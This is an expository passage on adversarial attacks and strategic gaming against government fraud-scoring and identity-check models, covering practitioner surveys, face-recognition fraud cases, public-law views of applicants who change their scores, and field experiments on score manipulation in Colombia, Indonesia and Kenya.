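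Researchers can also ask whether attackers have the access that published attacks assume. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about this. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 people answered all of them. The main questions were whether a third party could see or change the training data, submit cases to the model, read its outputs or obtain the model itself.

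In the most common arrangement, at 32.8 per cent, outsiders could submit cases and see the results but had no other access. In another 25.1 per cent, outsiders had no access at all. Only 4.1 per cent reported that outsiders could both access the model and submit cases, as white-box evasion requires, while 34.6 per cent reported the access required for black-box evasion. Outsiders could access the final training data in 6.6 per cent of cases.

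Practice differs most from research in the number of permitted queries. The last column of this table, taken from an earlier survey of black-box attacks, counts papers by the smallest number of queries their attacks needed.

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of practitioners | Black-box evasion papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
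| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – |

The remaining 19 per cent did not answer. Companies tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most research attacks need a number in between. A lone benefit claimant who files one or two applications belongs in the second row. A ring with hundreds of stolen identities could move into the third row, where most published attacks start to work.

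The survey is a weaker guide to government than to industry. Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, professional groups and personal contacts, and more than three-quarters of the respondents' companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. Respondents reported the access they knew about, and the researchers warn that the real exposure may be greater. They do not dismiss any of the six attacks they studied, because some respondents met the conditions for each.

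### When a more robust model is worth its cost

The possibility of an attack may not justify a defence that makes the model less accurate. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris compare an ordinary model with one trained to resist attacks. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of all cases that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on other cases.

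If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

z = A × p

With an accuracy of 95 per cent and attacks in 1 per cent of cases, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This leaves out the computing needed to train it, which is 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount, according to the paper.

Errors seldom do equal harm in practice. An honest borrower whom a bank approves by mistake may still repay, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge, while a thief may already have moved the money abroad. If an error on an attack does r times as much harm as an ordinary error, their equation gives a break-even loss of r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p). The next table applies this formula to a model with 95 per cent accuracy.

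| Share of cases that are attacks | Errors cost the same | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |

The advice against robust models therefore depends on two numbers that an agency rarely knows. Small benefit advances belong near the left of the table, and border checks may belong near the right. The figure for p must also exclude claims like the thief's at the start of this section. Such claims are fraudulent, but a robust model would approve them too, so they are no reason to buy one.

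Raff and colleagues also rate the risk of poisoning, model theft and evasion for attackers with full, partial or minimal knowledge. They call only evasion with partial or minimal knowledge "realistic". They consider white-box attacks impractical because, for example, a criminal who can alter medical scans undetected could simply alter the patient's record. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements about an average company.

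Practitioners prefer cheaper changes to the process around the model. An agency could require proof of identity before it scores a case, or retrain the model often enough that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It could also check a random sample of cases thoroughly to estimate an upper limit for p, the share of cases that are attacks. If reviewers examined 300 random cases and found no attack, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true share was below 1 per cent. To get below 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 cases with no attack found. These figures assume that reviewers can recognise an attack, which would take more than a quick look at the form.

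Despite its title, the paper makes an exception for governments, which it says face a special risk because their adversaries include other states with enormous resources. It recommends that governments assess every model, make the most exposed ones more robust and reduce the remaining risk by other means. It also predicts that, as organisations close the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort.

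### Three ways past an identity check

Much of the practitioners' evidence from government concerns impersonation. From 2018, two people in China used other people's faces to get past the face check on the Shanghai tax system. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that they set up a shell company and sent invoices through the system to supposed clients. According to *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, they presented a generated video to the face check through an app that replaced the phone's camera.

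They needed to know what the check required a user to do, but nothing about how the model worked. They changed the video but not the tax records. Their gain is less certain. AVID reports that they collected $77 million, and Raff and colleagues describe the same sum as money obtained by invoicing the government. If the figure is the face value of false invoices to third parties, the pair may have kept much less.

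Both the face model and the ordinary security around it failed here. The model accepted a generated video as a live person, and the security let an app replace the camera. Raff and colleagues suggest registering users in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which would have stopped the fraud without a better face model.

The face comparison worked better in California. ATLAS describes a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims there between October 2020 and December 2021. Applicants had to verify their identity through ID.me, a private company whose software compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The man put stolen personal details on forged driving licences that carried photographs of himself in various wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. Dozens of the claims succeeded, and he received at least $3.4 million before the state and the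 company reported him. A court later sent him to prison.

He only needed to know that the software would compare two pictures. It correctly matched them, because both showed the same man. The failure was accepting the forged licence, and a more robust face matcher would have produced the same result. Comparing each new selfie with those on earlier accounts might have exposed him sooner.

Face morphing exploits the passport application. Software blends portraits of two people into one image that resembles both. One of the two people, usually someone with a clean record, applies with the blended photograph, and the passport office issues a genuine document that the other can use at a border. In 2018 the German activist group Peng! Collective announced that it had obtained a German passport this way. The photograph combined a member's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign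 policy chief.

The activists needed to know only that the office accepted photographs applicants brought with them. They changed one picture and gained a valid passport and publicity. Their protest did not test a border gate, but one could fail because a face matcher has to tolerate ageing, new haircuts and poor lighting, and a good blend of two faces falls within that tolerance for both people. Taking the photograph at the passport office removes the opportunity to alter it. Since May 2025, German offices have accepted only digital photographs, taken on site or sent securely by an approved photographer.

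None of these people tried to lower a fraud score. However, two of the three methods exploit the limits of face recognition, which is itself a learned classifier. Criminals who avoid the fraud-scoring model may still face another model at the identity check, so an agency that shifts spending from fraud scoring to identity checks still has to ask how a learned system fails.

ATLAS also contains attacks that nobody has carried out against a real target. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports on one such entry. Working in a test environment, testers from iProov, a company that sells biometric checks, fed face-swapped video into the remote identity checks that banks and other firms run on new customers. Their result shows that the method can work, but not that criminals use it or how often it would succeed against a government service.

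### The fraud ring as an adversary

The man in California did most of the work himself, but a ring can divide it among its members. Some buy or steal identities, some fill in applications, some answer follow-up questions, and some supply bank accounts and move the money before anyone can recover it. No member needs to understand the whole system, and if one is arrested, the others may be able to continue.

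Linda Miller of the Program Integrity Alliance, an organisation concerned with fraud against government programmes, interviewed investigators about such networks. In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, she reports that the networks submit hundreds of scripted applications. When online applications fail, they try different scripts at call centres. When the agency blocks one approach, they adjust the details and start again. This account is second-hand and gives no figures or named cases, but it is the most direct description of how the networks respond to refusal.

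A defence that covers only one channel is weaker when attackers can switch to another. If the invented agency scores online claims but not telephone claims, a refused ring can avoid the model completely by telephoning. An agency also needs to link its records across channels, or each retry will look like a first attempt by a new person.

Suppose, as before, that an unreviewed payment is worth 15, and that each application costs a ring 3 in identity and labour. The ring breaks even if one application in five succeeds. Against a defence that stops 95 per cent, it receives an average of 0.75 per application, for a net loss of 2.25. If software reduces the cost to 0.3, the ring makes a profit of 0.45 per application against the same defence. With 10,000 applications it makes 4,500, and the agency has to turn away 9,500 false claims.

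Automation can therefore make fraud profitable without making any single claim more convincing. The extra applications also take up reviewers' time, so honest people whom the model flags will wait longer.

Miller expects AI agents to bring about this change. She describes software that could fill in the forms, upload invented documents, answer verification emails and speak to a call centre, while learning from each refusal across thousands of applications. She says the architecture for such agents exists today but does not document a ring that runs one from start to finish. She also predicts forged documents whose hidden data, such as creation times and photograph locations, will be consistent enough to pass forensic checks. The scripted applications and the switch to call centres come from investigators' experience, while the agents and these forgeries are forecasts.

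In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues quote this prediction but found no real incident involving adversarial examples.

### How much a thin record proves

Miller only partly agrees with the practitioners who tell agencies to look for threats outside the model. She accepts that criminals use stolen identities and volume, but argues that they are also learning to attack the models and that agencies are not prepared. She believes fraud rings already evade detection by adjusting filing times, locations and account ages to stay below the threshold. She expects agencies to fall further behind, because every change to a fraud model may need a privacy assessment and a fairness audit, while criminals can try something new every day.

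The shortage of documented attacks is weaker evidence against Miller's view than it seems. An agency that pays a false claim without suspicion has no reason to record it as an attack, and attackers who find a method that works have good reason to keep it secret. Few organisations are looking for attacks, either. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to answer questions about such attacks. Miller says that most government agencies do not test their models for hidden triggers, though she cites no survey of them.

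Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, on a scale of 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50, possibly because many respondents were guessing. The researchers dropped the question because the answers carried too little information to analyse.

Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title. In their conference poster, they call the search for gradient-based attacks a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide. They say that real attackers may compute gradients, and ask for research into forensic methods that could show whether an attacker did.

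How well agencies search for attacks on fraud models matters more than how many they have found. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an official thinks such attacks are equally likely to be common or rare. If agencies test so little that common attacks would still go unrecorded 80 per cent of the time, finding no recorded attacks lowers the probability that they are common from 50 to 44 per cent. If agencies tested well enough to leave only a 10 per cent chance of missing common attacks, the same finding would lower that probability from 50 to 9 per cent.

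The argument from silence also has limits, because it could be used to defend a claim about any undetected threat. Police catch fraudsters, often through bank transfers or informants rather than the model, and can then examine their phones and computers. If many rings trained copies of government models, some of those investigations should have turned up the tools. Enough detail emerged in the California and Shanghai cases to reveal a set of wigs and a false camera. This is a reason to doubt that sophisticated attacks are common, but it is only weak evidence against trial and error, which leaves behind only a list of applications and their results.

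Most agencies should spend first on identity checks and links between channels, since the documented losses are there. Miller's main proposal is to hold regular exercises in which analysts try to evade the agency's own model. These exercises cost much less than making every model robust and would show whether evasion is feasible. To find out whether anyone is actually evading the model, investigators would need the original documents, device details and submission times of claims the agency paid, as well as those it refused.

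## The public-law view: applicants with rights, and officials who also manipulate

Analysts who try to evade their own agency's model, as Miller recommends, act as a criminal would. Public lawyers don't accept that everyone who lowers a score should be seen as a criminal. A claimant can lower her score by waiting until her bank account is older, by getting her employer to correct a late income report, or by lying about what she earns, and only the lie is wrong. An agency that calls all such claimants adversaries has made a political judgment, before hearing from any of them, that its score deserves protection and that they are the danger.

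The objection is especially strong when the state makes the decision. Claimants did not choose the features and cannot take their claim elsewhere. They have rights to apply, to correct their data, to be given reasons and to appeal, and some of these rights help them change their scores. The score may also treat them unfairly, as DWP's figures on older claimants suggest. Officials who set the threshold, define fraud and record outcomes can distort a system far more than most applicants can, because they influence every claim that follows and an applicant controls only one or two.

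### Attacks that protect people from a system

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, put this argument to security researchers. They quote DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which in 2019 announced a challenge to make machine learning "safe and incapable of being deceived". DARPA did not specify in the announcement who the systems should be safe from or who might deceive them. A face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

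They describe three kinds of attack that could do good:

- Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Someone could use it to find out whether a face-recognition company held their photograph, and whether they had grounds to sue.
- Evasion could let a photographer publish pictures of a protest after altering them so that software does not detect the faces.
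- Recovering a hidden model could show whether a lender's decisions depend on race or gender. Albert and colleagues discuss this under model inversion, which usually means recovering private data, but it is really model extraction.

Extraction is the most relevant of these to benefits. Albert and colleagues say it may be one of the only ways to check a black-box system for unlawful factors. British claimants are slightly better off, because DWP publishes the results of its fairness tests. But the department withholds the model's features, so the public must rely on an assurance that nationality is not among them. An outsider could test that assurance by rebuilding the model, but would need to collect results from a large number of real claims.

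Defences can also make a system more intrusive. In a scenario that Albert and colleagues admit may seem far-fetched, a state uses face recognition against peaceful protesters. When the protesters put on masks, the state adopts software that can handle covered faces. The protesters then try clothing, and later glasses, with patterns that confuse the software, and the state switches to iris scans or to recognising people by their walk.

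If claimants at the invented agency learn to file at noon, the agency could easily replace filing time with a feature that they cannot change so quickly, such as their postcode. Security engineers would usually approve, but honest claimants cannot quickly change their postcode either. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) points out that relying on postcode, income or occupation can shift errors onto people who live in worse neighbourhoods, earn little or do manual work.

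Albert and colleagues want companies that sell machine-learning systems to refuse to harden them for clients where human rights or civil liberties are at risk. They take the idea from efforts to restrain the spyware trade, and concede that voluntary rules in that trade have had limited success in preventing abuse. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a benefits model, because the same change may stop a fraud ring and also burden claimants with unusual records.

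The comparison with protest is also limited, because a protester who hides her face takes nothing from other protesters, while a person who gets a false claim paid takes public money and may make the agency stricter with the next claimant. The argument is therefore strongest where the state uses the system abusively, and it does little to justify ordinary fraud.

### A later date, a coached answer and a forged payslip

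Bambauer and Zarsky set that kind of abuse aside. They assume the features the decision-maker uses are legal and ethical, and consider how to judge people who exploit them anyway. They define gaming much as economists do, as changing the estimate without changing the quality being estimated. They use the word neutrally, to cover motives that range from parasitic to noble.

They distinguish four ways of doing it: avoiding the system, changing one's behaviour, falsifying an input, and obfuscating, which means adding misleading data to make the system unreliable. More than a million Facebook users obfuscated by checking in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, after a rumour that police were using check-ins to identify protesters.

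Bambauer and Zarsky judge gaming by how it affects people's autonomy, the accuracy of decisions, the fair distribution of gains and losses, and the effort both sides waste. They deliberately do not rank these four considerations, so their scheme can clarify a dispute without settling it. Three acts at the invented agency illustrate the scheme's uses and limits.

Suppose first that a claimant files a month later than she could have, so that her bank account no longer looks new. She has changed her behaviour, but everything on her form is true. Bambauer and Zarsky's own examples include drivers who take a longer route on New Year's Eve to avoid police checkpoints, whether or not they have been drinking. If many claimants wait, a new account becomes a less reliable sign of fraud. The effect on fairness may be worse than the effect on accuracy, because only people with savings can go without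 the money for a month. The agency has a good reason to give account age less weight, but no reason to penalise the claimant.

A fraudster can also wait a month to file, but the agency can investigate her lie about income without treating other applicants' late filing as suspicious.

The coached answer is harder to classify. An adviser may help a claimant describe irregular work fully, in the terms the rules use. Her score falls and her entitlement stays the same, so Bambauer and Zarsky's definition of gaming covers her, even though the agency now has better information. The definition also covers a claimant whose employer corrects a late report. Bambauer and Zarsky say that gaming usually increases error, but their definition includes people who are correcting the state's mistakes.

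Coaching has no fixed legal status either. Bambauer and Zarsky treat preparation courses for the SAT, the US college entrance test, as everyday gaming, but also mention the prosecution of people who trained others to beat lie detectors. For a benefit claim, a workable test is whether the adviser helps the client to say something true or something both know to be false. An adviser who has noticed that a certain phrase gets claims paid, and recommends it only to clients for whom it is accurate, falls between the two. That may be lawful, but it favours people who have advisers. Bambauer and Zarsky also suspect that people see such behaviour as shrewd in the rich but as cheating in the poor.

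The forged payslip is a falsified input, and the law on falsified inputs is clear. US statutes punish false statements on tax returns and under oath, and a forged document supporting a benefit claim belongs in the same category. Bambauer and Zarsky grant that even a criminal who avoids detection exercises some autonomy, but they expect that other interests will typically outweigh it.

Albert and colleagues would not separate the three acts like this, because they focus on the system's purpose. They do not defend forgery against a lawful benefits office that hears appeals. But if the office used claims to track dissidents, their argument would count against helping it resist any of the three acts. The two papers therefore address different stages of a decision. An agency must establish that its system and features are lawful, which Bambauer and Zarsky assume, before it can decide which behaviour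 by applicants it must tolerate and which it may punish.

### Gaming inside the agency

Officials can also falsify inputs. Bambauer and Zarsky's harshest example is a confession obtained by torture. Courts treat confessions as strong evidence of guilt, and police who force one have manufactured that evidence. Under US law, using a forced confession at trial violates the defendant's right to due process.

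Gaming by officials who work with learned classifiers is usually less dramatic. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people in late 2016, most of them officials and contractors who built such models for governments or managed the projects. The interviewees worked in tax, policing, justice, child protection and other fields in five unnamed countries, not including the United States. The researchers found them through freedom-of-information requests, news databases and introductions. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the interviewer took notes instead of recording because public bodies often forbid taping and people may speak less frankly on tape.

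The study's design can show what kinds of problem occur but not how common they are. The study is also ten years old. Most of the people interviewed were close to the models, so their remarks about auditors and police officers give only one side of the relationship.

The head of analytics at one tax office worried that auditors would game the model if they knew how it worked. The office told auditors what the model was meant to predict, such as bankruptcy within six months, and for which group, such as businesses with minor problems. It withheld each business's risk profile and indicators because auditors might base their investigations on the indicators instead of the model's output. The office believed it could check the output for bias, but it had no such control over an auditor's own idea of what a risky business looks like.

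A caseworker at the invented agency who has heard that new accounts matter might likewise pull the honest newcomer's claim for review, even though the retrained formula clears it. If several caseworkers did so, newcomers would face extra checks that no fairness test of the scores could detect.

Secrecy inside the agency also makes auditors' work harder. An auditor who doesn't know why the model chose a business may miss the suspicious item and cannot explain the choice to the owner. A tax analyst in the study valued models that staff could explain, particularly when a case went to a tribunal. The analyst's agency had once introduced a model that correctly refused deductions the agency had wrongly allowed in earlier years. So many people complained that the agency built a tool to give call-centre staff an explanation for each caller. An agency that used such a tool while keeping the model's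 reasons from its auditors could end up giving callers information that the auditors don't have.

Veale and colleagues describe another concern from a different tax agency, where auditors investigated fraud with a model's help and their findings became labels for later models. If auditors' earnings depend on what they find, an auditor who discovers a first case might wait for more to accumulate before acting. Nobody in the study reported seeing this happen. If it did, the agency's records would meanwhile understate the fraud its staff knew about, and a model could learn from those records.

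These auditors may believe they are doing their job well, whereas the usual insider in a threat model acts from greed, friendship or a grudge. Permission checks would not stop the auditors, because they have authorised access. An agency would learn more by recording when an auditor first suspected fraud as well as when the case closed, and by having someone else confirm a sample of the labels. It could also compare the cases staff pull for review with those the model selected.

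Staff can distort a model without gaming it. In one police force, intelligence officers investigated car washes after a tip-off. The force's model of human trafficking then predicted trafficking only at car washes, because officers had found it there.

### Callers who raise somebody else's score

A malicious informant needs no access to the system. Child-protection hotlines are an obvious target because their staff have to take reports from strangers seriously. The Urban Justice Center's *NY State Child Abuse Hotline Shortfalls Lead to Unnecessary Investigations* (2024) reports that New York's hotline staff cannot judge a caller's credibility and know only what they hear in a call, which typically lasts under half an hour. The state screens out only about a quarter of calls. A false report can therefore lead to an investigation even when no algorithm is involved.

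Where staff also use a model, the report's effect might last longer. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes a model that, since August 2016, has helped call screeners in the Pittsburgh area decide how to respond to reports. Associated Press (2017) reported that the model drew on more than 100 variables, including a family's previous involvement with child welfare. It gave each call a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that someone would report the family again or that the authorities would remove a child from home.

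If an unfounded call counted as previous involvement, it could raise the family's score the next time anyone called. A second malicious call, perhaps from the same former partner, could also count as the repeat report that the model was built to predict, even though nothing had changed in the home. This is an inference from the 2017 description, and the county may have changed the model since. Nobody appears to have documented a caller who manipulated a child-protection score in this way.

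An innocent caller did distort one police model, however. Veale and colleagues interviewed a modeller who was predicting when a force would need staff for missing-person cases. One mother called whenever her child was out after 10 p.m., and the child would turn out to be safe about half an hour later. The model learned that children go missing at ten o'clock, and the modeller had to remove her calls by hand. The modeller noticed the pattern because it was absurd, but a false and plausible report about a family would be harder to spot.

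An agency can reduce the risk by leaving unfounded reports out of the score, or by counting several calls from one person as a single report. But some unfounded reports concern real abuse that investigators could not prove, and it is difficult to tell whether anonymous calls come from the same person. Penalties for false reports could also deter neighbours and teachers who are honestly unsure from reporting.

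### The security reply

Security specialists can accept most of this and still include applicants in the threat model, because a list of what applicants can change describes their capability without blaming them. Some applicants may also be dangerous. A policing contractor told Veale and colleagues that gangs might sacrifice nine applicants to find a reliable way for a tenth to get a passport.

Leaving applicants out would also harm the honest ones. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that people who game a system shift burdens onto those who don't. Suppose an agency has enough staff to review 100 claims a day and picks the 100 with the highest scores, of which 40 are false. If 30 of the false claimants learn to lower their scores, 30 honest claims may take their places. The agency would then check 90 honest people instead of 60, and catch 10 false claims instead of 40. Bambauer and Zarsky expect the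 same in highway drug searches, because large smuggling networks have the most reason and resources to learn what police look for, so the searches increasingly fall on petty criminals and innocent drivers.

Public law gives agencies a reason to plan for gaming. US courts can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or capricious, and Bambauer and Zarsky argue that a severely gameable system might fail even that lenient test. Police may also violate drivers' rights if they keep stopping them on a known smuggling route after the smugglers have left it. How often applicants can game a model is disputed. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* argues that they can do so only in a narrow range of situations, even when agencies disclose a lot.

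The reply is right about what belongs in a threat model, but a neutral list can still lead to an unfair response. A charity worker involved with a child-abuse model told Veale and colleagues about a fear of "strategic withholding of consent at opportune moments". Some people who withhold consent are hiding abuse, and others are just using a right. If the agency counted refusals towards the risk score, it would penalise both groups. US courts have faced the same problem with police searches, and at least two appeals courts have held that police may not treat a suspect's withdrawal of consent as a sign of guilt, even though guilty people benefit from the rule.

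An agency can respect both views by recording, for every change that could move a score, who is able to make it and whether the law allows it. The list of who can make a change should include officials and informants as well as applicants. If a change is lawful, the agency can adjust the feature or verify the underlying facts, but it should not penalize the person for making it. Penalties should require evidence of a false statement or an abuse of office. The security team can work out most of who can make each change alone, but it needs lawyers, and preferably someone who represents claimants, to help decide whether the change is lawful.

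## Do people change their data when a score decides?

Economists and practitioners disagree about how many people change a score when they can. A list of who could change one, and of which changes the law allows, does not answer that question. Field studies in Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya offer some evidence, and experiments with volunteers show how well people respond to a rule they can see.

The Colombian and Indonesian governments both used a proxy-means test, a statistical formula that estimates how poor a household is from things an interviewer can record, such as the state of its home or the goods it owns. Governments use these tests where they cannot easily observe income. The formulas are simpler than most learned classifiers, but they give people the same reason to alter their data.

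### When local officials received the formula

In the early 1990s the Colombian government decided to direct its social spending at the poor, and carried out a Census of the Poor to find them. Each household received a poverty score based on its answers, and those scoring below a set cut-off were eligible for programmes that included health insurance.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, traced how people manipulated this system. At first the number of interviews rose around local elections, which suggests that some politicians timed them to win votes. After local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cut-off.

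Poverty does not change abruptly at an administrative cut-off, so about as many households should score just under it as just over it. Suppose 1,000 households score one point under the cut-off and only 600 score one point over it. Without manipulation, each side would probably have had about 800, so somebody has moved roughly 200 households from just over the cut-off to just under it.

Other evidence points to officials more than to households as the cause of this break, although the break alone can't show who was responsible. It appeared when officials obtained the formula, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. A family gains as much from health insurance whether its mayor wins narrowly or easily, so families acting alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The working-paper version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* adds that the break was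 smaller in places with more community organisation. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of households manipulating their own data by hiding assets or by borrowing and lending children.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites the cost as equivalent to 7 per cent of Colombia's National Health and Social Security budget. Some of that may not have been waste. An official could lower the score for a poor family the formula had misjudged as easily as for a political supporter, and either change would add to the break.

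Applicants can produce such a pattern too. Georgia also uses an eligibility score to decide on social assistance, and there is evidence that households there manipulate their scores around a threshold.

An agency can easily check its own scores for a break. At the invented agency, manipulation might show up as a surplus of claims just below the threshold of 0.5. But this test works only if people know the threshold. A claimant who has to guess will try to score well below it, so her claim will not add to the surplus.

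### False answers and real purchases

The Colombian study had to infer manipulation from records, but a randomised experiment in Indonesia tested directly whether households respond to what a score measures. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards to the census of 25 million households that it uses to target aid.

Only households in some provinces were asked the new questions, so the census could not be used to compare them with households elsewhere. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, used a separate survey six months later. Households in the provinces with the new questions reported fewer televisions, though the difference later faded. Television sales did not change, and neither did reported or actual ownership of SIM cards.

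Björkegren and colleagues put the fall in reported ownership of flat-screen televisions at 16 per cent, citing an earlier version of the study. For every 100 households that would otherwise have reported one, about 84 did. Households may have had less reason to hide a television from a separate survey than from the census that helps to decide who gets aid, so the effect on the census could have been larger.

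People apparently hid their televisions rather than going without them. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the score probably does little to distort what people buy, which should reassure economists worried about the side effects of aid. Hiding televisions is still a problem for the agency, because its formula uses the answer on the form, so a household that hides one looks poorer than it is.

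The evidence on sales is also weaker than a census of 25 million suggests. *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies*, a study summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports a sample of 297,276 households in 34 provinces. The government assigned whole provinces to one group or the other, so the comparison has at most 34 units, and a small change in sales would be hard to detect.

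### Paying people to look like high earners

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. By one estimate, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time of the experiment described here. Borrowers know that their behaviour affects the score. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, wanting a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in their mobile accounts.

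For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates these lenders, and 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed it. The app recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial rules kept the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

The researchers trained this simple score with LASSO, a machine-learning method that fits a weighted sum to past data and drops features that contribute little. They allowed at most three features so that participants could follow the rule on a small screen.

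The experiment went through three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, participants received the same payment however they used their phones, which showed their normal habits.
2. In simple weeks, the app paid or charged them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. A shilling was worth about one US cent.
3. In the final weeks, it offered up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that they had some trait, such as a high income. Some participants saw the formula and could try out different behaviour on an earnings calculator, and others learned only which trait paid.

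The simple weeks showed how hard each behaviour is to change. An extra shilling per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, though this estimate is imprecise. The same reward for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Some participants seem to have enlisted their friends, since payments for missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, possibly to ask for a call. People responded less to charges than to rewards.

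Björkegren and colleagues then trained a second, robust rule that allowed for these responses. In their model, a typical person changes a feature by its weight divided by its cost figure. The standard rule for income took off 0.395 shillings for each text sent, and the cost figure for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts that a person who knows the rule will send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule took off only 0.107 shillings per text, which reduces the predicted drop to about three.

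People differ in how easily they can change their behaviour, so the researchers could not correct the data by subtracting the same change from everyone. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th, so after gaming, the data partly reflect who is good at it. Much of the robust rule's advantage came from allowing for this variation.

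Participants who knew only the target often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. When told to look like high earners, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although high earners did the opposite. Across all traits, 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the formula was hidden, and 75.4 per cent did when participants could see it. Most individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

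The next table shows how this affected payments, pooled over income and seven other traits. The error is roughly the typical gap between what a person received and what the researchers would have wanted to pay given that person's real characteristics.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody games the rule | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Predicted error if people see the formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |
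| Actual error, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23 per cent. When the researchers published the robust rule instead, its error was 9.3 per cent higher than that of the hidden standard rule. The difference between the two published rules was statistically significant across all the traits but not for income alone.

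The second row of the table matters more for the dispute about whether people game scores. The economic model used the measured costs to predict that publishing the standard rule would more than double its error. People did game the rule, but its error rose much less than predicted. The prediction was nearly right for the robust rule, which gave people less to gain. An agency that used the model to forecast the damage to an easily gamed score could therefore overestimate it badly, even after measuring the costs.

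The effect was smaller for income, the trait closest to a benefit decision. Publishing the standard rule increased its error by only about 4 per cent, an imprecise estimate from fewer than 100 weekly observations in each group. Participants also had little to gain, because the income formula started from a constant of about 300 shillings and the average payment was 334. A typical participant who responded exactly as the cost figures predict would have gained about 5 shillings, far less than is at stake for someone who needs a benefit payment to buy food.

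Other features of the experiment made gaming easier than it would be in a public service. The researchers invited people to do it, nobody risked a penalty, and during enrolment each participant discussed how to change different kinds of phone use. The formulas were also easy to read. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix that focus groups struggled with decimals, so the app might offer 3 shillings for every 10 texts instead of 0.3 shillings for each.

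The score was weak, since phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. Even without gaming, the typical error was about as large as the average payment. Gaming could reduce accuracy more if the score were more accurate to begin with.

### Misreading a published rule

The standard theory assumes that people who can see a rule understand it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested this in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* by giving people a limited budget for changing their features. The rule was the same simple type as the invented agency's, and the cost of changing each feature rose in three steps.

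Participants tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. They made larger mistakes when the rule had more features or very unequal weights. When the weights were similar, some also put a disproportionate amount into whichever feature started lowest.

In the invented claim, suppose the false claimant believes the weights on account newness, income mismatch and filing time are 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, when they are actually 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

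1. She thinks her claim scores 0.71 and has to fall by 0.21. It really scores 0.73.
2. She files at a normal hour, which she believes takes off 0.125. It takes off only 0.10.
3. She reduces account newness by 0.19 to cover what she thinks is left, and expects to score exactly 0.5.
4. Her claim now scores 0.54. She has spent 8.6 on the changes, and the agency still reviews it.

The honest newcomer would waste less but get the same result. If she held the same false belief, she would only file at a slightly more usual time, and her score would fall from 0.58 to 0.54. An agency that published only a vague explanation of its score could mislead both women in this way, but the honest one has more reason to expect that following the explanation will work.

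Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that an agency can lose as well as benefit when people game its rule badly. Some people who deserve a good decision stop short of the threshold, or give up because they think reaching it would be too hard. Some who don't deserve one change more than they need to and get through. If enough people fall into these two groups, the agency would make fewer serious mistakes with applicants who understood its rule perfectly.

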